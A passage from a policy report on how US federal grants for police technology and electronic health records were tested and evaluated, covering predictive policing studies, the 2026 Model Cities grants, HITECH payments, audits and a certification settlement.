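The Justice Department had no such count for predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. In April 2021, Senator Ron Wyden and six other Democrats asked the department which agencies had bought these tools with its grants. They also asked whether it had rules to ensure the tools were tested for efficacy, validity, reliability and bias. The department replied about nine months later, in early 2022. Peter Hyun, the official who signed the letter, left most of the questions unanswered, according to Gizmodo's *Justice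 Department Admits*.

Hyun wrote that the department had no "specific records" confirming how many JAG recipients used predictive policing. Officials had identified five cities, including Bellingham, Washington, and Fremont, California, with grants ranging from $12,805 to $774,808. The list may contain a mistake, because Hyun described the largest grant as paying for predictive software called "PEN Registers", but a pen register is a device that identifies the numbers someone calls from a phone. He had more information about the competitive Smart Policing Initiative, under which researchers evaluate the projects.

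This does not prove that the five cities failed to test their software. By the arithmetic in the earlier example, a $60,000 test would not be worthwhile for a $12,805 purchase, whoever was paying, but it could easily be for a $774,808 one. The missing records are a bigger problem nationally, because the department cannot arrange a shared test or compare towns' results without knowing which towns bought the tool.

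The Justice Department funded a 2013 guide in which RAND, a research organisation, warned of weak testing of predictive policing tools. According to Gizmodo, RAND found that very few police departments using these tools had evaluated either the predictions or what police did in response. In January 2024, lawmakers called on the Justice Department to halt its funding for predictive policing.

### What the 2026 grants require

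Federal money for police technology remains plentiful. In June 2026 the COPS Office offered $700 million for purposes that included hiring, school safety and technology (Putman, 2026, *DOJ unveils $700M in COPS grants*). That month the Justice Department also launched the Model Cities Initiative, a competition for nearly $300 million. The department's announcement, *Making America Safe Again*, says winners may buy AI systems, drones, licence-plate readers and real-time crime centres, where analysts monitor live feeds. By early November the department had picked four jurisdictions, which would receive an average of roughly $75 million each (Roebuck, 2026, *DOJ announces nearly $300M for hiring, technology and crime reduction*).

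Like JAG, Model Cities is not strictly an earmarked technology fund. In its funding notice, the Department of Justice (2026) encourages cities to adopt AI and drones, but the money can also pay for police officers, prosecutors, drug treatment and services for victims. In answers to applicants' questions, the Department of Justice (2026) added that the programme is not for stand-alone equipment purchases.

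The COPS Office's Technology and Equipment Program pays recipients that Congress has named. Its funding notices set quite different requirements from the Model Cities notices.

| | COPS Technology and Equipment Program | Model Cities Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Length of award | 24 months | 36 months |
| Local signatures | Police chief and mayor, or equivalents | Mayor, prosecutor, sheriff, council or other governing body, and others |
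| Federal control over purchases | Approval of purchases above $350,000 made without competition | Approval of the detailed plan, final budget and partners |
| Evaluation | Independent assessment "strongly" encouraged | City and department jointly review whether projects work |
| Reports | Financial every quarter, performance every six months | No schedule in the notice |
| Hold over the money | Suspension if reports are late or incomplete | Release as the city completes milestones |

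The requirement for the council's signature directly addresses one of the problems in Crump's cases, because a police department could not win Model Cities money without its city's governing body knowing about the application. But Oakland's council also gave its consent, and a council that signs might not know much more than Seattle's did in 2008. The estimated budget has a single line for "technology", and the application's narrative need not name every product. The department awarding the grants approves the detailed plan and the final budget after choosing the winners, and the notice doesn't require the council to vote on either.

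Some cities looked hard at the Justice Department's Model Cities offer. *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that New Orleans turned it down in September, the latest city to do so. The National League of Cities had earlier told its members that the programme presented "significant opportunities" but also raised questions about implementation, sustainability and federal involvement (Ors, 2026, *What Local Leaders Should Know About DOJ's New Model Cities Initiative*). Cities that refuse have considered whether to take the money, but they may not doubt that the technology works. Critics quoted in Ludwig's summary feared a police state. NPR's *The Justice Department is linking public safety money to immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that the grants also require cooperation on immigration enforcement.

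The notice requires more evidence of success from cities that take the money than the homeland security grants seem to have required. Applicants must explain how the department and the public will be able to measure their results, and must agree to review with the department whether the projects work. However, the notice does not require an independent evaluator, a comparison group or any test of an AI tool. Both reviewers would have a stake in the answer, because the city wants to keep its funding and the department announced the programme as a way to "demonstrate the effectiveness" of its own crime policy.

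The notice itself contains an example of the evidence that might result. It presents a 42 per cent fall in violent crime in Memphis since late September 2025 as a success of the federal surge there, without comparing Memphis to any other city. The gunshot detector in the invented trial would also have seemed successful by that standard. The problem is harder under Model Cities because a winning city may hire officers, install cameras, buy AI software and expand drug treatment within the same three years. If crime then fell by more than in similar cities, the comparison might suggest that the whole package had helped, but nobody could tell whether the software had. To find out, the city would need to introduce the software separately, perhaps in some districts before others.

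Because the department releases the money in stages, it could withhold payment for a citywide system until a pilot had produced results. But the notice asks applicants to list "key activities and milestones" with dates, and does not require any milestone to be a result, so a city could earn its next payment by installing the cameras on time.

The award agreements may be stricter than the notice. In June, Biometric Update's *US DoJ ‘Model Cities’ initiative links policing technology to federal enforcement priorities* reported that the Justice Department had not yet published detailed auditing, privacy or transparency requirements for the technology. The awards are cooperative agreements, which give the department a continuing role in the projects, so it could still require an independent test in each city's plan before approving the budget.

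## What did tests of grant-funded police technology find, and did the results matter?

The Justice Department already has a police grant programme that requires an evaluation, the Smart Policing Initiative, which its Bureau of Justice Assistance launched in 2009. Every police department that wins a grant must work with a research partner. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, pays for other evaluations directly. In evaluations of predictive policing, people who had helped to build a system reported benefits, while outside evaluators found little effect or could not tell whether it worked. By the time the outside evaluators published, the police had often expanded or replaced the system.

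### How the Smart Policing Initiative works

Police departments choose their own crime problem and compete for the money. In a 2012 fact sheet, the Bureau of Justice Assistance said that applicants had to find a research partner, show that they could collect and analyse data, and set meaningful measures of performance. The partner, often a university, usually helps the police define the problem and then evaluates their response. The bureau also pays CNA, a research organisation, to train and advise the grantees.

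The programme is small. From 2009 to 2011 it made 31 grants to 28 agencies, worth a little over $11 million in total. *The Strategies for Policing Innovation Initiative* (2019), by Sun, Coldren and colleagues at CNA, counted 72 projects at 57 agencies. By 2025 CNA had supported 124 projects at 96 agencies.

CNA grades each evaluation on the Maryland Scale of Scientific Methods, which runs from 1 to 5. A Level 1 study finds only a correlation between a programme and crime at one point in time. Level 3, which is now the minimum, requires a comparison between similar people or places with and without the programme, and Level 5 requires random assignment. Sun and colleagues report that the share of sites with a design at Level 3 or above rose from less than half in 2009–11 to more than three-quarters in 2013–17. These figures come from assessments that sites fill in while developing their projects,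 so some of the studies may have ended up weaker than planned.

A Level 3 study can still fall well short of a rigorous evaluation, because the scale does not measure independence. A research partner who helped plan a project has a stake in its success. In an academic journal's special issue on Smart Policing, each of the ten studies was co-written by the project's research partner and a police practitioner who had carried out the project. This arrangement gives researchers access to data and officers that an outsider might never get, but neither author is well placed to conclude that the project wasted money.

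The bureau promised in 2012 to publish results whether an approach worked, had no effect or did harm, and it has published some disappointing ones. White (2015), in *Challenges in Implementation and Impact*, examined projects in Cincinnati, Joliet and Lansing that did not reduce crime as much as their teams had expected. Cincinnati's team had enlarged its target area for robberies, which spread the effort more thinly. In Lansing, drug dealers stopped working fixed corners and arranged sales by mobile phone instead, so the police had to change tactics without enough analysis. But nobody knows how often Smart Policing projects fail. Thorkildsen (2025), in the dissertation *A Theoretical and Evaluative Review*, noted that no one had formally reviewed all the projects and their evaluations together.

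Many of the projects test ways of deploying officers, such as foot patrols, and involve little new technology. Milwaukee's 2015 project is an exception with a strong design, a randomised trial of body cameras run by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Officers with cameras made fewer stops and were less likely to receive a complaint, but the trial found no effect on their use of force. The evaluation was very useful because Milwaukee learned that cameras might reduce complaints but would probably do little to reduce the use of force.

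### Operation LASER

The Los Angeles police used one of the first Smart Policing grants to create Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). Analysts mapped gun crime to choose zones for extra patrols, and they scored people to produce a list of "chronic offenders" in each area. A person originally got five points each for being a gang member, being on parole or probation, having any prior arrest with a handgun, and having any violent crime on record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The twelve people with the most points went on the area's list.

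*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission, Office of the Inspector General, 2019) found that federal grants of $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014 paid for most of LASER. About 46 per cent of the spending, or $413,142, went to the research partner, the firm Justice & Security Strategies, and only about $84,000 went on equipment. (The police tracked LASER on a Palantir data platform that cost about $1.8 million a year, but they used the platform for much else.) The earlier reasoning about subsidised tests implies that a grant that pays this much for research ought to protect scrutiny.

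The grant paid for a test of the LASER pilot, which began in September 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 areas. The research partner, a firm that had also helped to design LASER, compared Newton with 18 other areas and found that violent crime fell significantly in Newton but not in the others. Homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large fall, but with only one area in the programme, nobody could rule out that some other change in Newton that year had caused it.

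The police then expanded LASER to three more areas in 2015 and to a total of 16 by the end of 2018. The inspector general knew of no study of these expansions. A January 2018 summary by the research partner still relied on the results from 2011 and 2012.

Meanwhile, local commanders had changed the programme. Of eight areas that the inspector general's staff visited, two did not use the points system, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Two did not follow up on the people they had listed. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but the Newton results could no longer show whether LASER worked in those places.

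The inspector general's figures are inconclusive. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the LASER zones and by 4 per cent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six, which is roughly what one would expect by chance. The records of police presence were also poor. Half of the 138,498 hours recorded for police vehicles in the zones in 2018 came from unmanned parked cars. In three areas the zone included a police building, so the time cars spent parked there was counted as crime prevention.

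The department suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, after critics attacked it at a public meeting and seven months before the inspector general's review appeared, so evaluation played little part in that decision. The Newton study did have influence outside the department, however. In May 2019, two months after the review, CNA published the ten-year history by Sun and colleagues, which presents LASER as a success and describes a Chicago project as building on it. They had probably written most of it before the review came out.

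### PredPol

The same review covered PredPol, a commercial program that uses ten years of crime records to mark small boxes on a map where crime is likely in the next 12 hours. The Los Angeles police first used it in their Foothill area in 2011 and later made it available to the whole department.

PredPol had better evidence behind it than LASER. In a randomised experiment in three areas of Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, about twice the reduction from patrols that followed human analysts' predictions. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) point out in *Predictions put into practice* that the software's developers co-wrote the paper on the experiment. A second study of the experiment found no significant difference in the proportion of minority people among those arrested.

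Several years later, the inspector general could not confirm that PredPol was still working. The department had two systems for recording how long officers spent in the boxes, and their records differed widely. For the Harbor area in 2018, one recorded 9 hours and the other 373. The most visited box, with 458 visits in a month, contained a police building. In January 2019, about 74 per cent of visits lasted less than a minute, so on many of them officers may have been driving past on their way somewhere else.

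The company was providing the software free at the time of the review, so PredPol wasn't a grant purchase. But the department had as little money at stake as if a grant had covered the whole price. It kept the program for another year. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, ended its use in April 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on the budget, and that an internal memo specified that activists' concerns were not the reason. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported that Moore put the projected cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

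This fits the idea that police departments evaluate a tool more carefully when they have to pay for it. The evidence is weak, though, because in April 2020 Los Angeles might have cut even a program it believed in.

### Shreveport's experiment

The National Institute of Justice paid for the development of predictive systems in two cities and paid RAND to evaluate them, so RAND did not depend on a vendor or a police chief for its fees.

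In Shreveport, Louisiana, police analysts built their own statistical model. They divided the city into squares 400 feet on a side and used past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate each square's chance of having at least one property crime in the next month. A map showed squares with a 40 to 60 per cent chance in orange and those with a higher chance in red.

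RAND published its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* in 2014. The city had paired six similar police districts and randomly chosen one from each pair to receive predictive maps in 2012. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups could pay officers overtime for special operations against property crime. The comparison was well chosen because police without predictive software still know where recent crimes happened.

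RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. However, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. With three pairs there are just eight ways to assign the maps, so even if all three predictive districts had beaten their partners, luck alone would produce that result one time in eight. (RAND also used the monthly changes within districts, which adds some information.)

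The police also did not carry out the experiment as planned. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the marked squares, but the meetings never happened. In the first four months, two districts under one energetic command had 35 per cent less property crime per month than their comparison districts. The third district, which used a different strategy, showed no significant change. The hours officers worked fell by more than 60 per cent over the trial, and the advantage disappeared. RAND could not tell whether the maps, the tactics or the extra effort had produced the early success.

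Officers may have learned little from the maps, since an experienced officer could probably have named most of the predicted hot spots. Shreveport's analysts had planned to update the predictions weekly but switched to monthly because the hot spots hardly moved.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's system predicted which people would become homicide victims. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology counted how often each person had been arrested with someone who was later murdered, or with an associate of such a person. In March 2013 the police put 426 high-scoring people on a Strategic Subjects List and told district commanders to act on it.

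Saunders and colleagues at RAND wanted to choose at random which high-risk people went on the list, but the police refused. The researchers could still compare people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, because some districts had few very high-risk people and filled their lists with lower scorers, while headquarters left some high scorers off. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and risk score. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273.

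People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the following year. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine of them were arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that detectives may have used the list to look for suspects. If so, a programme meant to protect potential victims was mainly helping the police solve cases, and the people on the list might reasonably have objected to that.

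After the list appeared, Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month than the earlier trend predicted, but the decline had begun before the list. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six months before it did, they found a similar or larger drop every time. An evaluation without this check could have called the programme a success.

The list probably failed for two reasons. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on it, so even perfect protection for everyone listed would have prevented less than 1 per cent of the killings. Commanders also received almost no guidance on what to do. The list went unmentioned in more than two-thirds of the district presentations that the researchers watched at police management meetings. Officers mostly contacted the people on it more often.

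The study appeared in August 2016, more than three years after the list. It evaluated the first version of the model, but by then the developers were on the fourth. They reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by the fourth version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is another example of an expiring test, although the police had no evidence that better predictions would help when officers still didn't know what to do with them.

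### Gunshot sensors as part of a package

Federal money has also paid for evaluations that include gunshot detection but don't isolate its effect. Chicago's later Smart Policing project expanded and evaluated district centres where officers and university analysts work together. The centres have gunshot sensors, surveillance cameras and software that predicts which blocks will have shootings. Sun and colleagues report early results in which homicides fell by 26 per cent and gun crimes by 33 per cent in the first two districts.

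Those figures lack a comparison with other districts, and gun violence was falling across Chicago at the time, a decline that Sun and colleagues also partly credit to the project. As with the Model Cities grants, even a good comparison would test only the whole package. The city was extending the centres to more districts during the evaluation, so it had a good opportunity to add the sensors to some before others.

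Miami's real-time crime centre raises the same difficulty. It combines gun detection with video, licence-plate readers and other systems, and according to the study that CNA describes, the combination helped police solve more cases. That may justify the centre, but a smaller city that can afford only one of those systems could not tell from the study which to buy.

### When the results arrived

| System | Money | First use | Evaluation | Decisions around that time |
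|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport maps | National Institute of Justice | 2012 | RAND, 2014 | Experiment already over |
| Chicago list | National Institute of Justice | March 2013 | Saunders and colleagues, August 2016 | Model already in its fourth version |
| LASER | Smart Policing grants, 2009 and 2014 | September 2011 | Research partner, 2012–13; inspector general, March 2019 | Expansion from 2015; offender list suspended August 2018 |
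| PredPol in Los Angeles | Free software by 2019 | 2011 | Trial with developers among the authors, 2015; inspector general, March 2019 | Dropped April 2020, over cost |

LASER's first evaluation was favourable and came early enough to affect the decision to expand. A second federal grant and an expansion followed, so the evaluation may well have mattered. The more sceptical review came when LASER was in 16 areas and the police had already suspended half of the programme. The evaluations of PredPol came before Los Angeles dropped it, but the police gave cost as their reason.

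Shreveport's police followed a better sequence, limiting the predictive maps to three districts during the experiment. RAND's report gave other departments a reason to ask whether predictive software would improve on their existing crime maps. The maps were also fairly cheap to try, since the districts using them spent an estimated $13,000 to $20,000 less than the others.

These systems date from 2011 to 2013 and used points, regression and counts of arrests, so their results are poor guides to the accuracy of the AI that police buy in 2026. But the practical problems could easily recur, because commanders can ignore predictions however accurate they are, and software now changes much faster than evaluators publish.

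### AI-written police reports

Many police departments are now considering software that drafts an officer's report, sometimes directly from body-camera footage. The most rigorous study so far found that it did not reduce the time spent on reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Some vendors have claimed reductions of 80 to 90 per cent, and some officers say the software saves them a lot of time.

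Testing whether report-writing software saves officers time should be much easier than testing whether predictive maps reduce burglary. Officers write reports on most shifts, and a department could randomly choose which officers get the software. If the vendors are right, an officer who spends two hours a day on reports would save more than an hour and a half. A trial with a few dozen officers could detect a saving of that size within weeks.

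Accuracy takes more work to test. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used three kinds of generative AI to write reports and found material errors in them. In one assault case, the notes recorded that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but the software wrote that the victim had refused to go. That difference could matter a great deal to the defence.

Vendors usually respond to such errors by saying that an officer reviews every draft. The Carnegie Mellon team also tested this safeguard, by asking experienced officers to correct reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better on a real case they remembered, though they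 might also do worse at the end of a long shift.

A few departments have checked AI-assisted reports themselves. Boulder's police tried a monthly audit comparing the reports with video footage, and Oklahoma City's police tried comparing them with reports that officers had written. Departments can repeat this kind of local validation after a software update.

Most departments will probably not do this. About three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and even New York's police have little reason to pay for research that would mostly benefit the country's 18,000 other agencies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a shared test of the kind described earlier, in which the National Institute of Justice would test every product and every major update and send the results to every agency.

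### Testing in 2026

There is little evidence on how carefully police departments adopt AI. The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) draws on an April meeting with leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast. It reports that 83 per cent of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool, 61 per cent had a person or committee responsible for governing AI, and 44 per cent had provided no AI training. A group of 13 can't produce a figure of 83 per cent, but all three figures fit a group of 18, so the institute may have counted people instead of agencies. Microsoft hosted the meeting and helped pay for it, and the leaders who accepted the invitation were probably more interested in AI than most.

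The institute does not report how many agencies tested a tool before expanding its use. One participant described examining the data behind a vendor's claims of success and finding a fundamental flaw in the method. That agency had someone who knew what to look for, but 44 per cent of agencies have trained no one, so many vendors' claims will go unexamined.

The Justice Department is funding some further research. In May 2026 the National Institute of Justice's *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Emerging Technology Implementation and Impact* invited proposals to study how police adopt new technology and how it affects public safety and budgets. Applicants had a month to respond. The institute expected to make four awards from a total of $3 million.

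The COPS Office expects its technology programme to hand out about $401 million this year, roughly 134 times as much. Four good studies could still be worth far more than they cost if they covered products that hundreds of departments were about to buy. But RAND took about two years to report on Shreveport, and Chicago's evaluation took more than three. At that pace the new studies would appear in 2028 or 2029, when the COPS Office's 24-month awards from 2026 will be ending or over.

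## What did US payments for electronic health records achieve, and how were recipients checked?

The US government spent far more on computerising medical records than on any of the police programmes described above. Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009, it paid hospitals, clinics and doctors more than $30 billion, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals adopted electronic records much faster as a result. But officials mostly checked that a product had passed a laboratory test and that the buyer claimed to be using it. When hospitals tested their installed systems in 2018, the systems still missed about a third of dangerous prescriptions.

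### How a doctor got paid

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and can warn a doctor who is about to order a drug the patient is allergic to. In 2009 about 91 per cent of American hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based doctors had not adopted electronic records, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Record Programs* (2014). Congress offered incentive payments to hospitals and doctors who treated patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, or Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Two agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) handled the payments, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) oversaw certification.

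Laboratories and certification bodies authorised by ONC first tested software companies' products against ONC's technical criteria. A hospital or doctor then had to make "meaningful use" of a certified product. The law required recipients to use it in caring for patients, to connect it so that it could exchange information electronically, and to report data on the quality of their care.

Regulators turned this into a list of measures that would get harder in stages. In Stage 1, a doctor had to meet 15 core measures and five more chosen from a menu of ten. One core measure required the doctor to enter at least one drug order by computer for more than 30 per cent of patients on medication, and another required the doctor to keep the software's drug-interaction checks on. Stage 2, which reached the earliest adopters in 2014, required computer entry for at least 60 per cent of drug orders and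 30 per cent of laboratory and radiology orders. CMS planned a third stage for 2017.

To claim the money, a doctor entered the figures on a government website and attested to meeting the requirements. In the first year, Medicaid required recipients only to report that they had adopted, installed or upgraded a certified system. The median hospital payment from Medicare for 2011 was $1.6 million, and a doctor who started that year could collect nearly $44,000 over five years. From 2015, Medicare would penalise hospitals and doctors that had not met the requirements. A hospital due a 2 per cent rise in its payment rates, for example, would get 1.5 per cent in the first year.

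The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017) includes a schedule showing that a doctor who started in 2012 could collect only $240 less than one who started in 2011. The reduction grew to $5,500 for a doctor who started in 2013 and $20,200 for one who started in 2014. A cautious doctor therefore had a year to compare products at almost no cost, which is far more generous than the first-come, first-served queue for Kansas's gun-detection grants.

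### Adoption before and after the payments

Only short-term acute-care hospitals could claim the payments, so other hospitals could serve as a comparison group. Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year from 2011. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The yearly rise therefore increased by 11 points among eligible hospitals and 3.2 points among ineligible ones, and the difference of nearly 8 points a year is the estimated effect of the HITECH Act.

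Healthcare Innovation quotes several caveats from Adler-Milstein and Jha. The ineligible hospitals they used for comparison treat different patients and provide different care, but no better comparison group was available because the programme was national. The survey behind the figures had some problems with response. The researchers also could not separate the effects of the payments from those of other parts of the act, such as certification and the regional centres that helped small practices choose and install records.

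Another difficulty is that new technology often spreads slowly at first and then speeds up. Eligible hospitals were already adopting electronic records faster than ineligible ones when the payments began, so some of their later growth might have happened without the payments. But some ineligible hospitals may have adopted records because their neighbours had, which would make the estimate too low. An effect of 8 percentage points a year is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

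The researchers suspect that the payments worked so well because many hospitals already expected to buy electronic records eventually, and the money made the purchase a higher priority. If so, the government was partly paying hospitals to buy sooner. By 2015 it had paid hospitals $20.9 billion. A gain of 7.8 percentage points a year over five years comes to 39 per cent of hospitals, or about 2,000 of the 5,013 that CMS considered eligible, so each additional hospital cost a little under $11 million. The figure is so high because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought records anyway.

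In 2017, Adler-Milstein thought the payments might not yet feel like money well spent, given the problems with the records, but that they would in a decade. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) quotes her suggesting that governments should perhaps use such incentives more widely where markets fail. More than 95 per cent of hospitals and almost 90 per cent of clinics have since adopted electronic records, Co and colleagues report. Jha was more guarded, writing "Now the hard part: using them to improve care" in a social media post that Fierce Healthcare reproduced.

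### What the government measured

HHS had no regular way of knowing whether electronic health records were improving care. GAO found that the department and its agencies had 26 performance measures for adoption and use, most of which tracked participation, such as the number of doctors who had received a payment. They had no measures of quality of care, efficiency or patient safety, which the records were meant to improve.

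Officials said they expected no such benefits until at least Stage 3. GAO's auditors replied that HHS should choose its measures before then, so that it would have a baseline. A city has the same problem if it plans its evaluation only after switching on its gunshot detectors. HHS agreed that outcome measures would be useful but did not say what they would cover or when it would adopt them. Its agencies were running some one-off studies, including one on whether electronic prescribing reduced harmful drug events among people with diabetes.

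Recipients reported quality-of-care figures to the government, such as the share of patients who received a recommended treatment. But the laboratories that certified the first generation of software did not test whether it calculated these figures correctly. In 2012, 90 per cent of hospitals reported at least one figure based on very few patients (fewer than 25 for a full year of data), so a couple of unusual cases could change the result a lot.

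Some requirements rewarded activity whether or not it helped patients. To encourage doctors to share information, the programme required providers to adopt secure e-mail and count the messages they sent. *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017) reports that many organisations responded by setting up "dead letter boxes", where they could send messages just to meet the requirement. Providers could also avoid some of the harder tasks. Fewer than 15 per cent of doctors and other clinicians reported on an optional Stage 1 measure of how often they provided a care summary when sending a patient elsewhere.

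Independent research on quality of care gives the programme modest support. *Do Electronic Health Records Affect Quality of Care?* compares hospitals at different levels of use. Adopting a record system had no significant effect, but reaching meaningful use raised process quality by 0.19 to 0.43 percentage points. Process quality measures how often hospitals follow recommended steps in care, so about two to four more patients would get a treatment for every 1,000 who ought to receive it. The gain was larger at small and rural hospitals.

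This is a good reason to make payment depend on using a technology as well as buying it. However, it is hard to rule out that hospitals that reached meaningful use were also better managed, and following recommended steps doesn't guarantee healthier patients. *Health Information Technology Continues to Show Positive Effect on Medical Outcomes*, a systematic review, is more favourable, but it covers many technologies besides the records the government paid for.

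Gold and McLaughlin (2016) reviewed the act's first five years in the Milbank Quarterly, a health policy journal. The review found that most eligible hospitals and practices had electronic records in some form and were sharing more information. But getting them to adopt records had been easier than building what they needed to use and share the information well, and regulators had struggled to move beyond the "initial low bar" of Stage 1. According to Fierce Healthcare, ONC paid for the larger project that included the review. ONC had helped to write the requirements, so it had little to gain from a finding that the bar was low.

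### Sixteen drug codes

In May 2017, eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US sellers of health record software, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over the software's certification. The software was supposed to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes used in the certification test directly into the program. The software could then pass without the database lookup that the test was meant to confirm.

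The government also alleged that the software did not accurately log what users did, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for drug interactions, and did not let doctors transfer their data to another company's product as the rules required. All these claims remained allegations after the settlement, and no court found the company liable.

If the main allegation is true, the company could cheat because it knew which codes the laboratory would ask for. An AI developer can exploit a benchmark with published answers in the same way. Varying the questions makes this much harder. Software that recognised 90 per cent of drug codes would pass a test of 16 randomly drawn codes less than one time in five, and software programmed with only 16 codes would have almost no chance. The drawback is that honest companies use known tests to find and fix their own mistakes, which is presumably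 why ONC later gave companies advance access to its tool for testing quality figures.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the lawsuit under a law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. He received about $30 million of the settlement. Such rewards are a useful backstop, but they work only if someone with the right skills notices the problem and is willing to sue.

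The settlement put eClinicalWorks under much closer supervision than certification had. It required an independent organisation to assess the company's quality controls for five years and report to the inspector general every six months. The company also had to warn customers promptly about safety problems and give them updated versions of the software for free.

A certificate could go out of date even without any cheating. CMS revised its instructions for calculating quality figures, in some cases at least once a year, but ONC did not require companies to recertify their products after each revision. Two hospitals with certified software could therefore report the same measure but calculate it differently.

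### Taking the doctor's word for it

The record systems were certified, and buyers attested to how they used them. From May 2011 to June 2014, Medicare paid 250,470 doctors and other clinicians about $6.1 billion based on their own reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General picked 100 of these clinicians at random and asked them for supporting documents. Fourteen had not met the requirements and had received a total of $291,222. From this sample, the auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, or about 12 per cent of the total.

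With a sample of only 100, the true share of clinicians who fell short could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 per cent. Twelve of the 14 who failed did so because they could not produce documents, so the $729 million is not a measure of money spent on records that nobody used. Of these twelve, six had no assessment of their computer security, four could not show that they had ever generated a list of patients with a particular condition, and three lacked data on patient visits (one clinician had two of these problems). A thirteenth had reported on 90 days of visits when the rules required a full year. Only one had clearly used certified software too little, having seen less than 20 per cent of patients at a location equipped with it when the rules required at least half.

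The inspector general criticised CMS for doing very little to check the documents behind recipients' claims. CMS replied that it audited the claims it considered risky, but the inspector general's auditors found that these audits did not catch the kind of errors they had found in their own sample. CMS could have detected some mistakes without checking any documents. It made 471 payments, totalling $2.3 million, at the wrong rate to clinicians who had switched between the Medicare and Medicaid programmes, and it paid $11,760 to a clinician who had died during the reporting period. GAO had already recommended better checks on whether recipients met the requirements in April 2012, about a year after the payments began, and HHS had agreed with most of its proposals.

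Perfect audits would have recovered money for taxpayers but revealed very little about the software. The core measure on drug interactions, for example, required only that the doctor keep the checks switched on, so a doctor could honestly meet it with software that missed half of the dangerous combinations.

### What the installed systems missed

The best evidence on that question comes from outside the government's programme. The Leapfrog Group, a hospital safety organisation, offers hospitals a test of their prescribing systems. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its live system, and a clinician orders drugs that would harm them, often based on real cases of patient injury or death. The clinician records whether the system gives a warning or blocks the order. Most hospitals finish in two to three hours. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals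 that report warnings on too many of them.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average system caught 53.9 per cent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6 per cent in 2018. In 2018, hospitals averaged 85.6 per cent on basic checks, and almost every system warned about allergies. They averaged only 46.1 per cent on more advanced checks, such as whether a drug was unsafe for someone with the patient's diagnosis.

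These averages cover different groups of hospitals, with 157 taking the test in 2009 and 1,812 in 2018. All of them volunteered, and hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety than the rest, so results across all US hospitals may have been worse. A missed warning doesn't always harm a patient, since a pharmacist may notice the mistake. But some of the real cases used to build the test hurt or killed patients despite a pharmacist's review. Classen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer preventable drug injuries.

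Much of the problem seems to come from how hospitals set up the software. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug warnings that hospitals connect to their record systems, with every warning switched on. They compared the results with those from 358 hospitals that used the same database between 2017 and 2019.

| Type of dangerous order | Caught by the product as supplied | Caught by the average hospital, 2018 |
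|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Two drugs interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug is unsafe for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug is unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong way of giving the drug | 50% | 95.3% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |
| Orders likely to be fatal | 100% | 81.2% |

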